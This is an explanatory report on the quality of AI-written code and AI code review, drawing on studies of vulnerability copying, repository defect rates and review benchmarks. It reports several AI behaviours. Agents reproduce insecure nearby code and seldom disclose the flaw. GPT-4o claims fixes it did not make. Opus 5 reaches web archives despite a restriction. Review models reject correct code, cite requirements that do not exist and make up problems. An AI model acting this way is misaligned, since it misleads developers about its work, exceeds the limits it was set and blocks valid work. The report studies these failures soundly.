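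One task came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The missing code had to build a file path in a fixed amount of memory, so it needed to check that the path would fit. A neighbouring file contained similar logic, with the check in one version and without it in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions and included the check only when the file had one.

An answer passed if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old vulnerability no longer triggered it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed in 91% of attempts when the surrounding code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The average gap across five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, was 35.4 percentage points. Since compiling was the only check that the code worked, some passing answers may not have worked. This could inflate the scores in both versions, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

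The gap was probably larger here because the agents needed the surrounding code to complete the task. Sun and colleagues also chose places where a project had a similar flaw or could plausibly have one, so the 35-point estimate applies to those places, not to a typical change. In the backend experiment, they found little effect when the flaws in the neighbouring code were of a kind that could not occur in the new program.

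Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's conventions, a common request, widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32. In the backend experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, good or bad.

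The researchers then asked three of the agents whether their own vulnerable answers to the C and C++ tasks contained any bugs. The agents named the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate branch of the conversation why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their explanations. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the vulnerability in its final message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

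An agent can therefore often find a flaw it has just written, but only when asked. If every tool asked automatically, many of these flaws might never reach a reviewer. The 69.9% figure is a recall rate with no matching precision, though, because the researchers didn't ask the same question of agents whose code was safe. An agent that always reported a possible memory error would also have scored well.

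Copying changes the earlier calculation, in which a code base that gained 50 vulnerabilities a month and lost a fifth of its stock settled at 250. Suppose that agents also copy existing flaws, so that every 100 vulnerabilities in the code base lead to five more each month. Then:

**Long-run stock = new vulnerabilities per month ÷ (share removed − share copied)**

With these numbers the stock settles at 50 ÷ (0.20 − 0.05), or about 333. If the share copied reached the share removed, the stock would grow without limit. The 5% is invented. Sun and colleagues measured only one round of changes, and nobody yet knows how fast flaws multiply over many rounds in a project where people also review the code. Each repair also removes a flaw that agents might have copied, and secure surrounding code made new code safer. Developers who fix old code before handing work to agents would therefore lower both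 d and the existing stock.

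## Defects in AI-written code found in real repositories

Controlled tests show which mistakes models make, but not how many reach software that people use. To estimate that, researchers collect AI-written changes from real projects, mostly public ones on GitHub, and look for signs of later problems. Both steps involve guesswork, because researchers can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a piece of code, and some of its bugs may not have been found yet.

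### How researchers tell which code AI wrote

Coding agents often leave traces in a repository, which stores a project's code and edit history. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace.

- Some agents save commits under an account of their own, which a search can find by its email address.
- Others add a signature to the message that accompanies a commit, such as a line that lists Claude as co-author.
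- The coding tool Aider adds "(aider)" to the name of the developer who ran it.
- Many projects contain a settings file for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md. The file shows that someone set up the tool, but not which code the tool wrote.

Searching for only one kind of trace left by AI coding tools can miss most of their activity. A search for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits in the data up to late 2025, and adding message signatures raised the total to 850,157, about thirty times as many. GitHub Copilot left settings files in 92,276 projects but traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Some matches are also wrong, including author-name matches to people called Claude. When the researchers checked 495 matches by hand, all the account matches were correct, but only 75% of the signature matches were correct in the older data and 90.5% in the newer data.

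Studies of commits also provide little information about OpenAI's Codex, while studies based on AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, mostly describe it. The same commit data contain only 843 commits by Codex. AIDev has the reverse imbalance, with 814,522 pull requests from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Codex's work usually enters a project through a "squash" merge, which combines a change's commits into one and erases the agent's signature.

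Code that a developer copies from a chat window and commits under their own name carries no sign that AI wrote it. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of AI-written functions, searched 321,000 commits for up to 47 text patterns and found matches in only 2.2% of the commits. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about nine in ten changes eventually carried an AI label. That company may well use AI more than the average public project, but the gap is so wide that unlabelled AI code probably explains part of it.

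When researchers fail to identify code as AI-written, they count it as human-written. If 20% of AI changes and 10% of human changes contain a defect, but a third of the changes labelled human are AI-written, the human group will appear to have a defect rate of 13.3%. AI's defect rate will then look 1.5 times as high as the human rate instead of twice as high. This error makes any true difference look smaller, whichever side it favours.

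### Four signs of a defect

If the shop had merged its faulty order page, a developer might have reverted the whole change, but more likely someone would have added the missing "- 1" in a small bug-fix commit. Researchers find such commits by searching messages for words like "fix", then trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them, a method known as SZZ. A static analysis tool would probably report nothing, because the arithmetic is valid code and is wrong only for this shop. The fix would barely increase churn, the amount of rework code needs soon after merging.

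Each of these signs also picks up things that are not defects. A team may revert a good feature because it changed its mind, and a popular file has high churn because people keep adding to it. Reverts, fixes and churn happen after merging and depend on someone noticing a problem, so they reflect the defects that escaped review, not d, the number that reached it. If reviewers examine agents' changes more carefully than human ones, theirs could have a higher d even if revert rates are equal. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that changes by Copilot, Cursor and Devin (Cognition's agent) received more comments than human changes, while Codex's received fewer.

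### How often developers undo AI changes

In the census of 180 million repositories, developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but reverted commits from OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands is used more in new projects, where people experiment. The human commits came from the same projects, so this would explain the result only if OpenHands's commits were concentrated in the newest of them.

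*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared merged changes by five agents with merged changes by humans. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from AIDev projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The table shows revert rates from both the census and Kraishan. The census counted single commits, while Kraishan tracked merged changes for 90 days after merging.

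| Agent | What was counted | Agent's revert rate | Human revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | commits | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | commits | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider | commits | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Codex | merged changes | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | merged changes | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | merged changes | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Copilot | merged changes | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Devin | merged changes | 14.5% | 11.5% |

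Of the five agents Kraishan studied, only Codex and Devin differed from people by a statistically significant amount. Which agent wrote the code mattered more than whether an agent or a person wrote it.

The human rate of 11.5% is many times higher than the census's, perhaps because of how Kraishan found reverts. The method takes the file that each change altered most and searches the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of a revert. It may therefore count reverts of someone else's work on the same file, which would raise the rate for any agent that works in busy files. The human and agent changes also came from different mixes of projects, since all the human changes came from 810 projects where agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent changes did. Part of Codex's advantage could come from the projects where people used it.

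Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched agent and human changes more closely. They divided the period of agent activity in each Python project into quarters and sampled equal numbers of merged agent and human changes from each quarter, 2,275 of each in total. They then identified the ones later found to have introduced a bug. Agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

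### Which commit came just before the fix

Khosravani and Mockus also measured defects using the timing of commits. They took commits in which a person fixed a bug, found the previous commit to the same file, and noted whether an agent had written it. They divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. If an agent wrote 30% of the commits and introduced bugs as often as anyone else, about 30% of the fixes should follow its commits, giving a ratio of 1. The actual ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

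These ratios seem to favour AI strongly, but the researchers call them the weakest of their evidence on quality. Their data lacked between 15% and 46% of the most recent commits, so the commit that seemed to precede a fix often wasn't the real one. They checked their timing method against the usual line-by-line tracing on 357 pairs of fixes and files, and the two agreed on whether the earlier author was AI or human in 99% of cases. But such high agreement was almost inevitable because both methods blamed AI so rarely. The timing method did so in about seven cases (2.0%) and line-by-line tracing in about four (1.1%).

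The measure also leaves out bugs that agents fix. In the census, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had bug-fix words in their messages, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. If a developer asks Claude Code to repair its own mistake, the measure does not count the repair. Agents may also tend to work in files that people rarely touch, which would lower the ratio even if their code were no better.

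### Warnings from static analysis

Static analysis doesn't depend on a user noticing a failure. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies it to AI commits from more than 6,000 repositories. The researchers ran the tools on the code immediately before and after each commit, so that old warnings were not attributed to the AI. They then tracked each new warning to the latest version of the project to see whether anyone had dealt with it.

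Schreiber and Tippe (2025) scanned whole files instead in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the 7,703-file analysis that Surikov cites. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and collected files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. After they removed false matches, 7,117 files remained, and the tool CodeQL flagged a known type of weakness in 861 of them, which gives the 12.1%. Among Python files, the rate was 16.2% for ChatGPT and 18.5% for Copilot. The earlier *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) reported weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets, but it examined a different kind of sample, so the lower Python rates in the 2025 paper do not show improvement.

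The 12.1% is a poor estimate of AI's defect rate today. Most of the files credit versions of ChatGPT from early 2024 or earlier. Schreiber and Tippe also treated everything below the crediting comment as AI's work, but the median distance from that comment to the first flaw was 43 lines, so people may have written some of the flawed code. They note that developers who credit a tool may be less experienced than average. The figure also has no comparison group of human-written code, so it can't show whether AI raised the number of weaknesses.

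Kraishan compared agents with people by searching the lines they added for text patterns typical of eight weaknesses, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its median change was 495 lines long, compared with 52 for people. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and people were negligible. Pattern searches are easy to get wrong. An early version of the search mistook ordinary import statements for a weakness, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

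Changes meant to make software safer can also introduce weaknesses. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used keywords and an AI model to select 675 security-related changes from the same AIDev projects. They ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on the code before and after each change. Of these changes, 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new warning, for a total of 853. More than a third of the warnings concerned inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can exploit to make a program hang.

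Maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, merged 354 of these changes and rejected 219. Adding up the results for each agent gives new warnings in 51 of the merged changes (14.4%) and 29 of the rejected ones (13.2%). Review therefore did almost nothing to filter out changes that a free tool would have flagged. Reviewers may have rightly dismissed some warnings as harmless, and one rejected change had 109 warnings. But the result gives little reason to think people were screening AI's security work for this kind of flaw.

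### CodeRabbit's count of 1.7 times more issues

The best-known figure against AI code comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI code reviewer. Its *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 public changes that AI had co-written with 150 that showed no sign of AI. It counted 10.83 issues per AI change, about 1.7 times the 6.45 per human change. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI changes, and readability issues were more than three times as common.

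CodeRabbit classified the issues with its own system and presumably found them with its own review tool, so its results depend on the tool's precision, which the company's summary does not report. If the tool flags a style that AI often uses, AI code will score worse even when it works. The counts are per change, not per line, so longer changes would also have more issues. The company acknowledges that it could not confirm who wrote the "human" changes, though any AI code among them would have made the gap look smaller. It also recommends its own product as part of the remedy. These limitations don't make the 1.7 ratio wrong, but it is not a ratio of bugs, because an "issue" can be an unclear name or bad spacing. The ratio is also compatible with Kraishan's finding that agents introduce slightly fewer security patterns.

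### Why the field results look milder than the tests

Models failed nearly half of Veracode's tasks, yet the field studies mostly find that agents do about as well as people. Part of the reason is that the tests compare models with a correct answer, while the field studies compare agents with people, who also make mistakes. Veracode also chose tasks likely to lead models into errors, whereas Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers used agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks.

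People also discard much of what agents write. In Kraishan's data, maintainers merged 43% of Copilot's changes and 54% of Devin's, compared with 76% of human changes. They merged 83% of Codex's, so rejection at review cannot explain Codex's low revert rate. Developers may have thrown away Codex's failed attempts before opening a change, which public records would not show. A team that merged everything its agents produced would probably not see the same revert rates.

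Some defects also take longer to appear than the studies last. If a constant share of the remaining defects came to light each day, and half had done so within a year, only about 16% would appear in the first 90 days. This delay lowers the revert rates of both human and AI code without necessarily changing the ratio between them. It would favour AI only if AI's mistakes took longer to notice than people's. Some might, because Chong and colleagues found wrong patches that passed every test. No study here followed changes long enough to check.

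Together, the field studies are fairly good evidence that the agents of 2025 did not cause a surge of visible defects in popular open-source projects. They are much weaker evidence about d, because they mostly cover code that remains after people have chosen the tasks and filtered the results. The agents have also changed since then.

### Whether AI changes are larger and more intricate

Agents' changes tend to be somewhat larger than human ones, but the difference depends heavily on the agent. In Kraishan's data, the median human change had 52 lines, compared with 61 for Devin, 63 for Codex, 76 for Copilot, 96 for Cursor and 495 for Claude Code. In a small sample from the census, the median OpenHands commit added 52 lines and the median human commit added 28. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no overall difference in lines changed between agent and human changes, though Claude Code's and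 Devin's were larger and Copilot's were smaller. They looked only at merged changes and balanced the two groups within each project, which may have removed differences that came from where people used agents or what maintainers accepted.

The size of a change also distorts some of the quality measures. Kraishan measured churn as the number of later commits to a change's most-altered file per 100 lines in the whole change. One later commit gives a 52-line change a score of 1.9 but a 495-line change a score of 0.2. Claude Code had the lowest median churn of any group, at 0.5 against 5.3 for people, but much of that gap could come from the size of its changes.

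There is less evidence on how intricate AI-written code is. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' sample, Claude Code's changes touched more files than human changes did, while Copilot's touched fewer. Kraishan found that Claude Code also wrote the most nested code, with conditions and loops typically four levels deep instead of three. None of these studies recorded whether a bug was visible in the diff, which also affects how well review agents find it.

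## How well review agents find known bugs, and how size and complexity change the result

Benchmarks for review agents estimate recall, the factor in the formula that better models are most likely to raise. The most informative so far is CRBugBench, the source of the earlier results on the four kinds of complexity. Yang and colleagues took 800 changes from two private code bases at one large company, in addition to the 1,000 public changes already described.

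### Collecting bugs that people had confirmed

Yang and colleagues collected two sets of 500 bugs from the public projects, all confirmed by someone having fixed them. Many earlier benchmarks instead compare an agent's comments with those of the original human reviewer. Yang and colleagues object that human reviewers leave trivial comments and miss real problems, so an agent can lose points for finding something the reviewer overlooked.

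Bugs in the "before merge" set came from review discussions in which a human reviewer had pointed out a problem and the author had fixed it before the change entered the project. The researchers started with about 1.4 million discussion threads and removed automated, very short and rejected comments. They then sampled threads from each project and used an AI model to discard comments about style, naming and other non-bugs.

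Reviewers missed the bugs in the "after merge" set, which were reported later and fixed in later changes. The researchers used SZZ to find the change that introduced each bug. Because SZZ can wrongly pick a harmless cleanup of the same lines, a model also judged whether the chosen change had introduced the bug.

The researchers checked 40 finished tasks by hand, and 37 described a real bug that a reviewer could have found. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

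In each task, the agent received a code change, its author's description, and the project as it stood at the time, without its later history. Nobody told the agent that there was a bug. It could search the project and run code, and it listed its findings in order of severity. Three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) voted on whether each finding matched the known bug, and the majority decided. The researchers also judged 40 of the reviews themselves and almost always agreed with the AI judges. The main score is recall within the first five findings.

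### Recall rose by half in five months

Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest Anthropic model in February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs. Opus 5 found 71.9% in July. The table compares the large models on the public tasks. Every model ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with its standard review instructions.

| Model | Before merge, top five | After merge, top five | Average, top five | Average, first finding only | Findings per review |
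|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% | 36% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 55.6% | 36% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 37% | 3.1 |

Every model did better on bugs found before merge, which is unsurprising because a human reviewer had spotted each of them by reading the change. Bugs found after merge are more relevant to escaped defects, because human reviewers had let all of them through. Opus 5 flagged nearly two thirds of these.

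Part of the improvement comes from longer reviews. Opus 4.6 usually stopped after two or three findings, whereas Opus 5 averaged more than six. Recall from the first finding alone rose much less, from 36% to 42%. A developer who reads five comments learns about more real bugs than before, but may also read more false alarms. CRBugBench does not measure precision, so it cannot show how many of the extra findings were wrong.

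By the formula for escaped defects, raising recall from 0.477 to 0.719 cuts the share of defects that escape from 61% to 42% if coverage and correct repair both stay at 0.9. That would offset a rise of about 47% in incoming defects. The volume of changes at the company that He and colleagues studied grew far more than that, though over a longer period. The calculation also assumes that an agent finds unknown bugs as often as known ones, which is probably optimistic, because bugs nobody has noticed are likely to be harder to find.

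Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends largely on how they built the benchmark. Human reviewers caught all the bugs in the "before merge" half and none in the other, so people alone score 50%, regardless of how many bugs human reviewers usually find. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points.

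The sum also assumes that people would review just as well if they could see an agent's comments. An experiment by Tufano and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, gives some reason to doubt this. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews shifted their attention to the issues in those reviews. They reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

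### Lower scores on private code

The same method produced 800 tasks from the company's code bases, which support online collaboration and office work. Four of the strongest models scored up to 25.5% lower on these tasks than on the public ones. Newer models again did better than older ones.

Some of the drop occurred because the bugs in the private code were harder to find. Only 22.8% of them were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. But adjusting for visibility explained only a fifth of the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that private code also requires more specialised knowledge, which models cannot have learned in training.

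Alternatively, the public scores may be too high. The public tasks come from popular projects, and models train on large amounts of public code, so the later fix for a bug that a model appears to discover may have been in its training data. The researchers deleted each project's later history, restricted internet access and found no cheating when they used AI to audit the agents' records, but these precautions cannot remove what a model memorized in training. The internet restriction was also incomplete, since Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages in one task. The private tasks avoid the memorization problem, so they are probably the better guide to how agents perform on a firm's own software.

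### How much size and complexity lower recall

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effects of size, mixture and visibility. This method estimates how each feature changes the odds that an agent finds a bug when the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance that the agent finds the bug divided by the chance that it does not, so a 72% chance means odds of 0.72 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.57. An odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies these odds.

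The odds ratio for larger diffs was 0.591 per standard deviation, a measure of how widely the sizes vary. For an agent with a 72% chance of finding a bug in some change, the chance for a change one standard deviation larger is:

**2.57 × 0.591 ≈ 1.52, and 1.52 ÷ (1 + 1.52) ≈ 60%**

The researchers measured size by the logarithm of the number of changed lines, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the number of lines by a fixed factor. The table applies other odds ratios from the same regression to the same starting point of 72%.

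| Difference from the starting case | Odds ratio | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more changed lines | 0.591 | 60% |
| One more kind of file in the change | 0.795 | 67% |
| The change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 57% |
| The bug concerns usability instead of correct function | 0.454 | 54% |
| The bug is of low or medium severity instead of high | 0.52 | 57% |
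| The bug is not visible in the diff | 0.38 | 50% |

Yang and colleagues report the last two odds ratios in the opposite direction, as 1.906 for severe bugs and 2.621 for bugs visible in the diff. If the effects of visibility and size do not strengthen or weaken each other, their odds ratios multiply. The chance of finding a bug then falls from 72% to about 37% when the bug is not visible in the diff and the change is one standard deviation larger.

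The programming language had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that code base size made no significant difference because an agent needs to understand only the code around a change, and how much code that is depends on the size of the diff. If so, AI could make a firm's software many times larger without making each change much harder to review, as long as the changes stayed small and their bugs remained visible.

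These associations may not be causal, because large changes may come from the most difficult parts of a project, and the regression can adjust only for features that the researchers recorded. If size itself lowers recall, a team could recover some of it by having coding agents submit their work in smaller pieces, as Yang and colleagues recommend for unrelated edits. Splitting related edits could make some bugs harder to find, because a bug that depends on two edits might not be visible in either diff.

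Agents and people were also good at different things in the benchmark. After adjustment, a human reviewer's odds of catching a maintainability problem were 2.7 times an agent's. A human's odds of catching a severe bug were less than half an agent's. A firm that replaced its reviewers with agents might therefore see fewer serious failures at first, but its code might slowly become harder to understand and change.

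### Whether newer models cope better with large changes

If AI makes changes larger, it matters whether better models also reduce the size penalty. Yang and colleagues fitted a second regression that allowed each effect to differ between models. The differences they describe concern the type of change. Opus 5 had its largest lead on new features and bug fixes, and a much smaller one on refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. They report no difference between models in the effect of diff size, so there is no evidence that newer models have reduced the penalty.

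Newer models can still find more bugs in large changes because they start from a higher rate. If the penalty is the same for both models, adding one standard deviation of lines lowers Opus 5's average from 71.9% to about 60%, which is still above Opus 4.6's average of 47.7%. The improvement between the two models multiplies the odds by about 2.8, so changes would have to grow by roughly two standard deviations to cancel it. This comparison is rough because it applies an effect estimated for individual tasks to an average over all of them.

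When one model replaced another, up to 8.9% of tasks went from success to failure even though the overall score improved. The figure was at most 1.2% when the replacement was Opus 5. A firm that upgrades its review agent can therefore miss some bugs that the old one caught.

### Why agents miss bugs in files they have opened

Agents usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. Across the six large models, agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, but they identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. In about 15% of runs they opened the file and reported nothing there, and in 24% they reported a different problem. Opus 5 did better, reporting a problem in the right file in 91.9% of runs and finding the bug in 75%.

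One reason may be that agents rarely run the code. Reading and searching made up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%. Opus 5 ran code slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (9.7% of steps against 6.9%) and worked for longer, with a median run of 35 steps against 17. In one task on yt-dlp, a video downloader, Opus 5 ran the proposed code on archived web pages and found that it worked on only two of nine.

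Agents can also take an author's word for what the code does. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing web applications, a code comment and the change description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did something else. Every model approved the change. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

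Such trust could be a particular problem when AI writes the code, because AI sometimes claims repairs it has not made, as GPT-4o did in tests by Chong and colleagues. People can also write misleading descriptions, but coding agents can produce a fluent one for every change.

### What more computing buys

Agents can review many changes at little cost. In CRBugBench, an average Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna achieved 78% of Opus 5's recall at 21% of the price. If a firm counts machine reviews, it can therefore raise review coverage almost as fast as it raises the volume of code.

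It is harder to buy higher recall. Yang and colleagues tried several ways to spend more on each review:

- **Longer reasoning.** GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from about 36% to 57% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. The cost rose 23-fold.
- **A different instruction.** Copilot's standard instructions favour a few important findings. When the researchers asked for a comprehensive list, Opus 4.8's recall rose by 5.8 points and the cost by only 10%.
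- **Several agents.** Letting five copies of GPT-5.6 Sol review a change and a further agent merge their findings raised recall by 4.7 points, at 5.55 times the cost.

The instruction that helped Opus 4.8 did not improve Opus 5's recall, which stayed level for bugs found before merge and fell by 1.8 points for those found after. Opus 5 already wrote long lists by default. A simple instruction that raises recall in one generation of models may therefore not do so in the next.

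Combining three different models raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 2.5 points on average, less than the 3.5 points from combining three copies of the same model. Using different models therefore had no advantage over repeating the same one in this test. But the differences are small and people wrote most of the code, so this does not settle whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

### A smaller study with a steeper fall

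*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much more pessimistic result. It tested five models on 150 samples and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.657 on diffs under 10 lines and 0.043 on diffs over 150 lines. Taken at face value, this would mean that AI review barely works on changes of ordinary size.

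The study cannot show that size was the cause. In 100 of the samples, a program had planted a standard bug, such as a missing security check, in a short piece of code, and none of these diffs was longer than 40 lines. The other 50 samples came from real projects and include all 48 diffs over 50 lines. The large diffs therefore also have real bugs, which are less obvious than the planted ones. Size alone does not predict the results well either, since the best scores came from diffs of 10 to 50 lines, not the shortest.

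The answers for the real samples are also doubtful. Kumar and colleagues extracted them automatically by treating every part of the code that a bug fix changed as the location of a bug, and they acknowledge that these changes may include refactoring. A model that found the real bug and ignored the refactoring would then appear to have missed a bug.

Their own cross-check suggests that this matters. Haiku 4.5 scored an F1 of 0.066 on their real changes, but 0.364 on 50 real changes from the Martian Code Review Benchmark, where people had chosen the correct answers. Their changes may have been harder to review, but an answer key with many errors would also produce this gap.

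Another result is impossible as described. Kumar and colleagues combined the findings of Haiku and Sonnet, keeping everything either model reported, and recall fell from 0.293 for Haiku alone to 0.226. Adding findings cannot remove correct ones, so the two figures must come from different ways of scoring.

The study also has only 14 diffs over 150 lines, and it comes from VibeOps, a company that sells AI code review. The CRBugBench team has a commercial interest too, since most of its members work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. In both studies, larger changes were harder to review. But CRBugBench has hundreds of public diffs over 150 lines, and its regression separates size from other features, so its more gradual decline is much more credible than a collapse.

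### When more context makes reviews worse

Many bugs are not visible in the diff, so one remedy is to show the model more of the surrounding code. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested this with eight models and 100 code changes. Its author is an independent researcher, not the Kumar of the VibeOps study. One prompt contained the diff and a summary of it. A second added related code from the project, and a third also added outlines of the tests. Models scored higher for raising the same issues as the human reviewers and lower for inventing problems.

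All eight models did worse with the extra code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.190 to 0.135, and to 0.122 with the test outlines. Two models improved slightly with the outlines but still scored lower than with the diff alone. Scores fell most on issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, where the extra code should have helped most. Even with the diff alone, the models found only 21% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

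Kumar concludes that the models could not keep their attention on the changed lines. But the extra context may also have pushed out some of the code under review. The prompts were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the diff was meant to fill only about 40% of the longest one, while the median change in the full collection added 158 lines. If some of the diff was cut, the test measured the effect of losing that code as well as the effect of adding context.

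The models in this test also answered a single prompt and could not choose what to read. The agents in CRBugBench could open any file, and their recall was much higher, although the two benchmarks use different models and different reference answers. Letting an agent find the relevant code itself probably works better than pasting in a fixed selection.

### Reviews that last several rounds

A code change can also become harder to review over several rounds, because the author revises it in response to comments and the reviewer must then work out which problems remain. Zheng, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) with MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 tasks from real reviews that lasted at least two rounds. At each round, seven models received the latest diff and the discussion so far. They had to list the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or reintroduced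 after a fix.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with a recall of 0.630, a precision of 0.579 and an F1 of 0.551. Its F1 fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.53 in the sixth and 0.29 in the tenth. GPT-5.2's F1 fell less, from 0.60 to 0.50. The late rounds contain few tasks, and changes that need ten rounds are probably harder, so the growing history may not be the only cause of these declines.

The mistakes do point to trouble keeping track of earlier review rounds, however. Four programmers sorted the models' errors by cause. In about a third of the false alarms, the model reported a problem the author had already fixed. A quarter of the missed defects had come up in an earlier round and then dropped out of the model's later reviews. In another 15% of misses, the model took a partial repair for a complete one. This last error matters for f, the rate of correct repair, because it lets through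 a defect that someone had already found.

These scores only partly measure how well the models find bugs, because about 65% of the "defects" in MCR-Bench concern maintainability, such as unclear names, missing tests or poor structure. Zheng and colleagues also gave the models prepared text instead of letting them work as agents, and none of the seven models is among the newest. The models were better at finding serious defects than trivial ones, which fits the CRBugBench results.

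### Correct code that models reject

A reviewer that rejected every change would catch every bug, but it would be useless because it would also reject all the correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how close some models come to this. They gave five models correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 short programming exercises and asked whether the code met the written requirement, without letting the models run any tests.

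GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of the faulty solutions to HumanEval, one of the three sets of exercises, but it rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it rejected 73.2% of the correct solutions. On MBPP, another of the sets, the share of correct solutions it rejected rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. The increase was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from rejecting 26.2% of correct HumanEval solutions to rejecting 36.0%.

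False rejections are a bigger problem when most code is correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer makes errors at GPT-4o's HumanEval rates. With the simple question, it would reject about 195 faulty changes and 210 correct ones, so just over half of its rejections would be wrong. With the longer prompt, it would reject nearly all 200 faulty changes but also about 586 correct ones, so three quarters of its rejections would be wrong. If coding agents come to write fewer defects per change, the share of wrong rejections will rise even if the reviewer's error rates stay the same.

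Jin and Chen sorted the models' reasons for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that the exercise did not contain. When the models correctly rejected code, they almost always described the symptom correctly but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the exercises, so a developer who followed the explanation might repair the wrong thing.

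The researchers also tested a remedy that checks rejections by running code. When a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, a program ran both versions on the exercise's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. If the original passed and the fix either behaved the same way or failed, the program reversed the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, but the models accepted slightly more faulty code.

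This remedy would be weaker in ordinary review, because the exercises come with tests that distinguish correct code from faulty code. A team that had such tests for every change would have much less need for a reviewer. The models are also old and the functions short, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform in large projects. The study still casts doubt on instructions that push a model to find more problems, unless the model must support each finding with a failing test.

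### Transfer to code that AI wrote

The biggest gap in this evidence is that none of these benchmarks was designed to test code written by AI. The public tasks in CRBugBench come from changes made between 2015 and 2026 in established projects that mostly predate coding agents, so people wrote most of the code. Applying its recall figures to AI-written changes assumes that AI's mistakes are similar to people's, or at least equally easy to find.

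AI's mistakes could be harder to find. Some agents write much larger changes than people do, and agents can copy flaws from neighbouring code. A review agent may treat that code as correct, as Opus 5 did with Elasticsearch, and approve the copied flaw because it matches.

On the other hand, AI's mistakes may be easier to spot in the repetitive tasks that developers tend to give agents. Researchers could test the assumption by applying the CRBugBench method to merged changes that carry an agent's signature, since people are already reporting and fixing bugs in them. They would need to record which model wrote each change, because a reviewer may do worse on code written by the same model it runs on.

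## Whether a model can catch its own mistakes

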